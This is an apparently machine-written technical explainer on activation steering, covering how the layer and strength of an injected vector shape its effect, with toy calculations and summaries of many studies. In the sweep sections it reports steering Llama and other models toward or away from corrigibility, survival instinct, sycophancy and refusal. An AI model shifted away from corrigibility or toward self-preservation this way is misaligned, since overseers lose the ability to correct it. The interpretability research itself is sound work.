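# How the effect of activation steering depends on the layer where the vector is injected

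## Steering a language model by adding a vector at one layer

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. To produce each word, the model computes a series of intermediate results called activations, which are lists of numbers. A researcher steers the model by adding another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one point in the series, and the model computes the rest from the changed values. A suitable vector can make the model more flattering, more likely to refuse requests, or more likely to talk about weddings.

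In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, an early demonstration of the method, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it completed "I hate you because", the completion changed from an insult to a declaration of love. They had to tune the vector's scale and the layer where they added it. Everyone who has used the method since has also had to choose a layer, and a bad choice can leave the output unchanged or make it worse.

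### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of fixed length and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

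A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}_l + \mathrm{mlp}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers up to $l$ have added, and researchers call it the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, in which what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

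A vector injected at one layer also affects later layers and can affect later tokens. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes the residual stream as a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. An injection changes a few cells in one row. The change carries forward to every later row in the same columns, and attention can spread it to the columns of later tokens.

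Vectors from different layers also have the same number of components and belong to the same running sum, so a vector taken from layer 10 can be added at layer 20, though it may not represent the same thing there. The shared format also makes possible the logit lens, in which a researcher applies the output matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there, to see which tokens already score highest.

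### Directions and differences in means

Steering rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream. Two vectors have the same direction if one is a positive multiple of the other, as with (1, 2, 0) and (10, 20, 0). Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05 or below −0.05, so a similarity of 0.3 between two layers' vectors for the same concept is low but much higher than expected by chance.

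The usual recipe for finding a concept's direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects $n_+$ examples that show the concept and $n_-$ that do not, runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at layer $l$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_l(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h_l(x_j^{-})$$

Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single examples, and careful pairing removes more. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter stands for the behaviour they wanted to capture, the other for its opposite, and they recorded the activations at that letter. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*,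 give the injection step in its standard form:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the concept. Studies add the vector at different tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token.

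A toy case shows the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose residual stream has three numbers per token, and let the concept be cheerfulness. At layer 10, two cheerful sentences give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), with mean (4, 1, 1). Two gloomy sentences give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 1). The difference in means is

$$v_{10} = (4,1,1) - (1,2,1) = (3,-1,0).$$

The third number varied from sentence to sentence but had nothing to do with cheerfulness, so it is zero in $v_{10}$. Suppose a new prompt has the activation (1, 2, 2) at layer 10. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes it to (4, 1, 2), and its cosine similarity with $v_{10}$ rises from 0.11 to 0.76. Steering with $\alpha = -1$ changes it to (−2, 3, 2), which is on the gloomy side.

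Suppose the same four sentences give a difference in means of (2, 1, 2) at layer 20. Its cosine similarity with $v_{10}$ is 5 / (√10 × 3), or about 0.53. Such a change in a concept's direction from one layer to another is called drift.

The strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen as carefully as the direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model and found that, as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. There is therefore a range of strengths at which the concept appears in the output, before the output collapses onto a handful of tokens.

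A given $\alpha$ has more effect on a short activation than on a long one, which complicates any comparison of layers. The toy vector $v_{10}$ is about 3.2 long. Adding it to an activation of length 3 changes that activation greatly, while adding it to one of length 100 changes it very little. In real models, residual stream activations generally get longer with depth. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotion in models that take text, sound and images, therefore sets the length of the injected vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length at each layer, 0.12 in the main experiments. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer when they looked for the best layer, and they warn that this could have skewed the result.

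### The extraction layer and the injection layer

The formulas above use the same layer $l$ to compute the steering vector and to add it, but the two layers can differ. The extraction layer is the one whose activations are used to compute the vector, and the injection layer is the one where the researcher adds it. For extraction layer $l$ and injection layer $k$, the general step is $h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha v_l$.

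Most studies still inject the vector at the layer they extracted it from. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) state in *Detecting the Disturbance* that they always do this. In a typical example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) extracts a vector at layer 40 and adds it back at the same layer, chosen so that half the network comes after it. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, they search over extraction and injection layers separately, but they report only the best score from the whole search because they are studying which text the activations should come from.

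When an experiment changes the extraction layer and the injection layer together, a good or bad result at layer 20 may be due to the vector extracted there or to injecting it there. Researchers use five designs to study the effect of depth, and each holds something different fixed.

The most common experiment is the **same-layer sweep**. For each layer in turn, the researcher extracts a vector and injects it at that same layer. Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 of Llama 2 7B this way. A sweep locates the effective band, the range of injection layers at which steering clearly changes behaviour without breaking the output. Practitioners need this experiment to choose a layer, but it can't separate the effect of the injection layer from the effect of the vector, because both change at every step.

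**Cross-layer transfer** means adding the same vector at different layers, for example adding a vector from layer 13 at layers 5, 10 and 20. If the vector works at a layer it didn't come from, part of what it encodes must be usable there.

Some researchers train a vector at each layer instead of extracting one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) start with a vector of zeros at one layer, freeze the rest of the model, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the vector so that the model solves more mathematics problems. They then repeat the training at another layer. Training searches for the vector that works best at each layer, so a poor result is hard to attribute to a crude averaging method. However, vectors from two layers may differ because training found two ways of earning the reward, not necessarily because one concept changed direction.

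**Angle measurements** show drift between layers directly, without steering. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computes a difference in means at every layer and takes the cosine similarity between layers. Henry points out that each layer's direction is estimated separately from the same examples, so the "rotation" such a study reports is a difference between estimates rather than an observed motion.

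The last design, **tracing an injected vector**, does follow the effect of an injection through the network. The researcher runs the same text with and without the injection and, at each later layer, subtracts the residual stream without the injection from the one with it. The difference is the injected vector plus the changes it has caused in the outputs of the layers in between. Sinii and colleagues use this to check whether a vector added at an early layer turns into the vector that training finds for a later layer.

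Some studies that use these designs also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present at that layer, but adding a vector there may still not change what the model writes.

### Scoring the result

The easiest score to compute is the probability the model puts on the multiple-choice answer that matches the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that in Llama 2 13B, adding the vector raised the average probability for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or modification, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.45. Tan and colleagues prefer the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. They measure this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line, and call the slope "steerability". For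 several behaviours, they found that nearly half the individual questions moved in the wrong direction, which a layer's average score can hide.

Answer probabilities cover only a single token, so they don't show whether the model would go on to write coherent text. To evaluate free text, researchers use a second model as a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour each reply showed on a scale from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues used a separate emotion classifier and compared each steered run with one in which they injected a vector of the same size in a random direction. This comparison helps separate the effect of the concept from the effect of any disturbance.

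A judge that looks only for the concept can easily mistake nonsense for successful steering. The benchmark paper *AxBench* (2025) scores fluency separately because a steered model can produce fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a human reader. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow its method in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An effective band measured this way may well be narrower than one measured by answer probability, even for the same model and vectors.

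### Layer numbers and relative depth

Raw layer numbers are a poor basis for comparing models because models differ in how many layers they have. Yang and colleagues steer at layer 20 in both Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives the relative depth, which is 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.48 in the larger. Wang and colleagues use relative depth to compare models with 28, 32 and 36 layers, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise compares its three models at equal fractions of their depth.

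A smaller source of confusion is that papers identify the injection layer differently. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* counts layers from 0, while *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) counts from 1. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a layer's input, while most others add it at the output. A one-layer difference between papers is therefore not evidence that the vectors were injected at different depths.

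### Why only some layers?

In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientious answers at one layer at a time. Compared with no steering, the model scored about the same when steered at early layers, better at layer 15, and worse at some other layers.

Nguyen and colleagues steered each layer with a vector extracted at that same layer. If the concept's direction had merely changed with depth, each vector would have changed with it, and steering could have kept working. The result therefore does not show that the direction exists at layer 15 and becomes something different elsewhere. Steering may work at only some layers because the direction changes, or because of something else that varies with depth, such as how many layers remain to process the added vector.

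## What the structure of the residual stream predicts about layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can write down how a vector's direction and the number of remaining layers each affect the result of an injection. Under different assumptions, we can then predict the results of an experiment that varies the injection layer.

### The effect of a small injection

Pick one number in the model's output to follow, such as the logit of a particular token, and call it $s$. An injection at layer $m$ changes the residual stream there by $\alpha v$. The later layers pass this change on, with alterations, to the last layer $L$, where it shifts $s$. If the injection is small, the shift is approximately

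$$\Delta s \approx \alpha \, g^{\top} J_{m \to L} \, v$$

The matrix $J_{m \to L}$ is the Jacobian of the later layers. It gives how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number at layer $m$ changes slightly, so $\alpha J_{m \to L} v$ is the resulting change in the final residual stream. The gradient $g$ gives how much $s$ changes with each number in that stream. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats everything between the injection and $s$ as linear.

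In the three-number toy model, the cheerfulness vector is (3, −1, 0). Suppose one layer adds half of the first number to the third, and let $s$ be twice the third number at the end. With $\alpha = 1$, injecting the vector before that layer adds (3, −1, 1.5) to the final state and raises $s$ by 3. If it is injected after that layer, it stays (3, −1, 0) and leaves $s$ unchanged, because the layer that would have carried its effect to the third number has already run.

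*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the same formula to build the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading activations. The lens averages the Jacobian over a thousand prompts and many token positions. At each layer, this gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary that tends to make the model say that token. The logit lens is the special case in which $J$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones, as one would expect if a vector injected early goes through much more processing.

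*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can diverge. The paper describes a small adapter trained to feed images into GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. For a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens favoured "dog" over "grass" on the dog's part of the image only from the middle layers on, while the Jacobian lens did so from layer 12 of 78.

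The formula is reliable only for small changes around the activation at which the Jacobian was computed. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), which relates steering to changes in a model's weights, notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of the injection's size. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. Very large injections behave differently because of layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block. As $\alpha$ grows, the rescaled vector gets closer to the direction of $v$ regardless of the prompt, and the blocks can add only a bounded amount to the stream. In the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

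Jacobians also differ between prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models, and found that the average stretched and shrank directions by factors unlike those of the individual matrices. An averaged Jacobian may therefore be a poor guide to a vector's effect on a particular prompt. The paper's theory describes the growth of a small change over $T$ layers as $e^{T\chi}$, where $\chi$ is positive for directions that later layers amplify and negative for those they dampen. Over 20 layers, a change grows to 1.8 times its original length if $\chi = 0.03$ and shrinks to 0.55 times if $\chi = -0.03$. A vector injected close to the output has few layers left in which to grow or shrink.

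### An illustrative model of the later layers

Let $A_k$ be the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Since every layer passes on its input and adds something to it, the Jacobian of all the later layers is a product, which can be multiplied out:

$$J_{m \to L} = (I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_{m+1}) = I + \sum_{k=m+1}^{L} A_k + \dots$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the vector reaching the end unchanged. Each $A_k$ represents one later layer's direct response to the vector, and the omitted terms represent layers' responses to the responses of other layers.

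A deliberately crude model keeps only the sum. Suppose that each layer $k$ reads the stream along a single direction $r_k$ and responds in proportion to what it finds there, and let $w_k$ be the amount by which this response moves $s$. The effect of injecting $v$ at layer $m$ is then

$$E(m, v) = \alpha \sum_{k=m+1}^{L} w_k \,(r_k \cdot v)$$

The untouched path also contributes $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, but this term is the same at every injection layer and drops out of a comparison between layers. The example is a simplified illustration, since a real layer reads along thousands of directions and layers respond to one another. It is useful because it separates two factors that a same-layer sweep mixes together, which are the layers still to come and how well the vector matches what they read.

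Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that this match matters. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's concept vector into a small part built from a few Jacobian-lens directions, which typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Before the model answered, they swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's vector from the same category. With the changes scaled to equal size, swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The test somewhat favours the small part, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. Even so, most of a concept vector can be nearly irrelevant to the behaviour being measured.

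For example, suppose that only layers 10, 15 and 20 matter, each with $w_k = 1$. A vector extracted at layer 12 has inner products of 2, 2 and 1 with these layers' reading directions. A vector extracted at layer 5 has an inner product of only 0.2 with each, because the model has barely begun to compute the concept at that layer. A vector extracted at layer 17 has an inner product of 1.5 with layer 20's reading direction.

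| Injection layer | 5 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the layer-12 vector | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the vector extracted at that same layer | 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

With a fixed vector and positive terms, injecting earlier never weakens the effect, because it can only add terms to the sum. The same-layer sweep instead produces an effective band that peaks at layer 12. Layer 5 is the best place in the table to inject a good vector, though a reader who saw only the second row might conclude that it is a bad one.

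The upper edge of such a band is better evidence of where the model uses a concept than the lower edge is of where the concept first appears. Weak results below the band may only mean that the early vectors are poor, which researchers can test by injecting a later layer's vector there. When Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their layer-13 vector, it worked even better at some earlier layers. Above the band, a better vector may not help, because the layers that use the concept have already run and their terms are no longer in the sum.

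Steering at a late layer can fail because the vector is poor. The case that it fails because too few layers remain is stronger if the same vector works in the middle of the network. The residual stream also carries a vector directly to the output from any layer, so one that points along a token's row of the output matrix raises that token's logit wherever it is injected. The upper edge may therefore be later for a test of whether the model says "wedding" than for a test of whether it reasons more carefully. In the Jacobian lens, the last few layers switch from the concepts the model is working with to the token it is about to produce.

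The assumption of positive terms is the weakest part of the argument. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, a layer often writes a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. They computed layer Jacobians to see which directions this affects. Among the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, many had an eigenvalue near −1, so the next layer roughly cancels them. Others had an eigenvalue near 0.5, so the next layer strengthens them by about half.

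If an injected vector lies in a direction with eigenvalue −1, the next layer cancels it, so it doesn't reach later layers. The illustrative model can't represent this because it omits how layers respond to one another. If a fixed vector has a weaker effect when injected earlier, and the strength was suitable at both layers, that would therefore be evidence that some terms are negative or that something removes the vector on the way.

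### Why the same vector is a different dose at different layers

Each block reads a copy of the residual stream that layer normalization has rescaled, so it responds to how far the injection has turned the residual stream vector. This depends on the length of $\alpha v$ relative to the length of that vector.

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the stream's length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer on average between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold over the whole stretch. Suppose that it is 100 at layer 8. At the same rate it is about 400 at layer 40. Now inject a vector of length 20, perpendicular to the stream:

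- At layer 8, the injection is 20 / 100, or 20 per cent of the stream's length, and turns the stream by about 11 degrees.
- At layer 40, it is 20 / 400, or 5 per cent, and turns the stream by about 3 degrees.

If later layers neither amplify nor dampen the vector, the early injection shrinks from 20 per cent of the stream to 5 per cent by layer 40, so the layers after that receive the same dose whether the vector is injected early or at layer 40. The early injection also reaches layers 9 to 40, the earliest of them at a much higher dose. That can make it more effective, or it can disrupt early processing and spoil the output.

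The prediction changes if injections are matched by percentage instead of by vector length. A 20 per cent injection at layer 40 needs a vector of length 80, four times as long as the vector that the last layers would receive from a 20 per cent injection at layer 8. Later injection could then look stronger even if every term in the sum is positive. The prediction that earlier injection is never weaker holds for a vector of fixed length, and only while the injection is small enough for the approximation to work.

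Experiments show that steering strength affects which layers work best. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which steers Gemma 2 2B with a fixed coefficient at each layer, reports that large coefficients harm performance at early layers and that later layers generally do better, as one would expect if a coefficient that suits late layers is too large for early ones. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), layer sweeps at different strengths found different best layers. For native accents, $\alpha = 2$ reduced transcription errors most at late layers and did little at middle layers. At $\alpha = 5$, the middle layers did better than the late ones, where results had become unstable.

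### Three ways of setting the strength

Researchers have no common unit for steering strength. Raw coefficients are hard to compare even between models of similar size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average stream lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model at the steered layers. A coefficient of 10 on a vector of length 1 would be a 29 per cent change in the Llama model and well under 1 per cent in the Qwen model.

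**The raw difference in means** is the simplest choice. With $\alpha = 1$, the injection moves the average example without the concept to the average example with it, so the data set the scale. Panickssery and colleagues kept this length when comparing layers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how steering towards fear changes a vision-language model's judgement of hazards, also uses it. At layers 22 to 24 of that model, the stream's length was 244 to 391 and the difference in means was 33 to 59 long, so strength 1 was a change of roughly 14 per cent of the stream's length. An injection as long as the stream would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, so the study rejected the stream's length as a unit. This objection applies only to injecting a whole stream's length, and someone working in fractions could choose 0.14.

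**A fraction of the stream's length** allows a comparison across layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength as

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r_l}$$

where $r_l$ is the average length of the unsteered stream at layer $l$. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) fixes this fraction directly, by reducing the vector to length 1 and multiplying it by a chosen share of the stream's length. An average over tokens can still mislead. The average of 1,577 in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* came from tokens of the prompt, whereas the tokens the Qwen model generated averaged about 840. An injection of length 1,000 was thus 63 per cent of the stream by the first figure and 119 per cent by the second. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by scaling the injection to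 each token's own activation.

Injections that are the same fraction of the stream's length may not have equal effects. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) places a change of about 3.8 per cent at the noise floor in its own experiments, but this doesn't establish the threshold at another layer or in another model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which scales injections by the stream's length, steering collapsed at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, at 92 per cent of its depth. The stream was about 188 long there and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients added a vector 2.5 times as long, and the study attributes the incoherent output to this increase. But the injection was the same fraction of the stream at both layers, so if relative size were all that mattered, steering should have worked about as well at layer 24 as at layer 22.

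**Standard deviations along the direction** measure the injection against the model's ordinary variation. The researcher projects a sample of activations onto the steering direction, takes the standard deviation of the results, and injects a multiple of it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one standard deviation in its main experiments and tests values from 0.5 to 8. Unlike the stream's total length, this unit reflects how much the stream normally varies in the steering direction. If a stream of length 100 varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, one standard deviation in any direction would be only about 1.6, but a direction in which real activations vary widely could have a standard deviation many times larger. The standard deviation also depends on which text the sample comes from.

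The choice of unit can reverse the trend of dose with depth. Suppose an early layer has a stream of length 100, a difference in means of length 10 and a standard deviation of 12 along that direction. At a late layer, where the model separates the concept more cleanly, let the three values be 400, 60 and 32. As a share of the stream's length, the injections are:

| Setting held constant across layers | Early layer | Late layer |
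|---|---|---|
| 1 × the raw difference in means | 10% | 15% |
| 0.1 × the stream's length | 10% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation along the direction | 12% | 8% |

All three rows would count as sweeps "at constant strength". Trying several strengths at each layer and comparing the best results is safer. Raj partly does this, first scanning every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then testing nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. This procedure would still miss a layer outside that window that needed a larger strength.

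### Four reasons an injection can fail

An injection that does nothing useful at some layer may have failed for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

1. **The vector points in the wrong direction for that layer.** The extraction may have picked up something other than the concept, or later layers may read the concept along another direction. If a vector from a different layer, or one trained at this layer, works there, the original vector was at fault.

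2. **No later layer is left to use it.** A vector known to work elsewhere then fails from some depth onwards, and raising the strength doesn't restore the behaviour. Output scores that depend directly on a single token may still respond.

3. **Later layers remove or distort the vector.** Its direction may be right where it goes in and wrong a few layers on. A researcher can detect this by tracing the injected vector.

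4. **The dose is wrong.** Too small an injection leaves the output as it was, and too large a one breaks it. A range of strengths at the same layer will usually distinguish this from the other reasons, as long as the score includes fluency. With answer probabilities alone, an overdose can look like a vector with no effect or the opposite effect.

These reasons can overlap. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very large injections because the next layer can cancel small ones. If so, a larger injection would partly make up for the removal. They did not test this with steering vectors.

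## Layer sweeps for behaviours and personality traits

In one of the earliest layer sweeps, Turner and colleagues found that steering worked best at an early layer, a result that later sweeps mostly did not repeat. They steered GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with a vector for weddings and measured how many completions contained a wedding-related word. Without steering, about 2 per cent did. Steering already worked at the first layer and became more effective up to layer 6, an eighth of the way through the model, where the success rate passed 90 per cent. It was less effective at later layers. However, the same paper states that middle layers work best, as earlier work had suggested, and its other wedding experiments use layer 16.

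In the paper's running example, the vector is the difference between the activations for "weddings" and for a blank space. After only a few layers, this difference probably represents little more than the word itself, so injecting it early may work much like adding "weddings" to the prompt. A completion that repeats "wedding" without making sense also scores well on a word count. Neither advantage would help much with a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because a model can be sycophantic without using any particular word.

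### One layer for every behaviour

Panickssery and colleagues ran layer sweeps on the chat versions of Llama 2 for seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate rewards ("myopic reward"), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. At every layer, they extracted a vector for each behaviour, added it with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. Within each model, the effect peaked at nearly the same layer for all seven behaviours. The peak was at or near layer 13 in the 7B model, which has 32 layers, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has 40.

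Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with more datasets, mostly from the collection of evaluation questions that Panickssery and colleagues had drawn on. For many of the datasets they plotted, the best layer was 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, 30 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B and 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The relative depth of the best layer therefore varied from 0.38 to 0.54 across models, but was similar for most datasets within a model.

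Based on these curves, Tan and colleagues used layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 in Qwen for all 40 of their datasets. Steering worked poorly on several datasets. To check whether these needed a different layer, Tan and colleagues repeated the sweep on the worst of them. The best layer stayed the same for almost all, so a bad choice of layer is unlikely to explain the poor results.

A sweep on refusal found a similar best region, but the evidence is weak. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Gemma 2 2B refused malicious requests when steered at each layer. It tested a difference-in-means vector and a method that edits the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features. Both worked best at about layers 8 to 13. However, the unsteered model already refused 94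 per cent of the 200 requests in the main test, so even the best layer could add only 12 refusals. Steering at layer 10 raised the refusal rate to 99 per cent with the difference in means and 100 per cent with the autoencoder. Small differences between good layers therefore mean little.

### Tuning the strength at each layer

Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, and Tan and colleagues used the same range of multipliers at every layer. The shared peak could therefore in principle be where a multiplier of about 1 happens to suit the model.

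In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) searched over layer and strength together in Llama 2 7B Chat. They tested eight layers from 0 to 31 and fourteen strengths from 0.5 to 300, both adding and subtracting the vectors. The five behaviours were myopia, wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They excluded any setting at which more than 5 per cent of the answers were invalid, or at which the model gave the same answer, such as "A", more than 95 per cent of the time, which could have been mistaken for a steering effect.

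Layers 10 and 15 worked best, on either side of layer 13, the best layer in the earlier sweeps of this model. The best strength changed with depth. For adding the myopia vector, it was 10 at layer 10 but only 2 at layer 15. Even with the strength tuned, the middle layers were still the most effective. The grid had no layers between 5 and 10 or between 15 and 20, so it cannot show exactly where the effective range begins and ends. The lowest strength tested, 0.5, may also have been too high in some cases, since it was the best strength for adding the agreeableness vector at both layers.

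In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tuned the strength on a much finer grid of layers in three newer models. They used five of the seven behaviours from the Llama 2 study, with 300 questions per behaviour for extraction, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. At each layer from 10 to 31 they tried strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, a total of 110 steered runs per behaviour in each model, and kept the strength with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that matches the behaviour. The table gives test accuracy without steering, then with steering at the layer and strength that did best in validation.

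| Behaviour | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.34 → 0.92 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.90 |
| Hallucination | 0.32 → 0.96 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.74 |

One of the largest gains, from 0.24 to 0.98 on the myopic-reward questions, is partly an artefact, because steering made Gemma choose A or B on some questions where it had chosen neither. Its unsteered answers to those questions began with "As", probably the start of "As a language model".

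In the per-layer curves for Llama and Qwen, the best layers all fell between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy in Llama, which peaked at layer 20. Llama has 32 layers, so layers 11 to 18 are at relative depths of 0.34 to 0.56. The sycophancy peak deserves little weight because steering raised Llama's score only from 0.86 to 0.88, a difference of one question out of 50. An accuracy of 0.8 on 50 questions has a standard error of almost 0.06, so a sweep of this size is often too noisy to show which of two neighbouring layers works better.

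Some of these layers worked better than others even at their best strengths. Hundia and colleagues also report the accuracy at a layer they chose using a statistic of the training activations instead of a sweep. For myopic reward in Gemma, that layer matched the best one. For hallucination in Llama, with each layer at its best strength, accuracy was only 0.48 at the chosen layer against 0.80 at the best one, so the gain was almost three quarters smaller.

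### Best layers that differ between concepts

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to testing every concept at the same layer. A concept that fails at that layer may have a good vector that would work at another, but a fixed-layer test would record the concept as unsteerable.

The study covered 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some were traits, such as evil or sycophancy, some were styles, such as professional or hedging, and others were topics that the model brings up regardless of the question, such as the sea or the Golden Gate Bridge. The vectors came from comparing replies to 100 questions under five pairs of opposing instructions. A judge model then scored the steered replies to another 100 questions from 0 to 100 for both the concept and coherence, and the result was the average of the two scores.

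Each search covered every layer and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5. That makes 720 combinations in the 80-layer Llama model, too many to test, so an optimiser tried 50 of them, using the earlier results to choose each new one. For some concepts, a wide region of layers and strengths gave nearly the best result, while for others a small change in either setting lowered the score steeply. The search needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95 per cent of its best score, but this varied widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of 10.7.

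The best layers differed between concepts in all three models, but not to the same extent:

| Model | Layers | Where most best layers lie | Relative depth | The other best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 14–17 (14 of 20 concepts) | 0.54–0.65 | 2, 19, 24, 25, 25, 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 28–34 (16 of 20) | 0.45–0.55 | 37, 39, 42, 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 24–45 (19 of 20) | 0.30–0.56 | 5 |

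In Gemma 3 27B, layer 30 is the best layer for eight concepts, which looks much like the shared peak in Llama 2. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers are spread over more than a quarter of the network, and no layer is best for more than four concepts.

Some of the outliers are probably weak evidence of where steering a concept works best. The most extreme is the professional style, which did best at layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 of Llama and layer 49 of Gemma 3 27B, with a score of about 93 each time. Chat models tend to write formally even without steering. If a model already scores high on this concept, a gentle injection at almost any layer will leave the score high, so which layer scores highest is close to chance.

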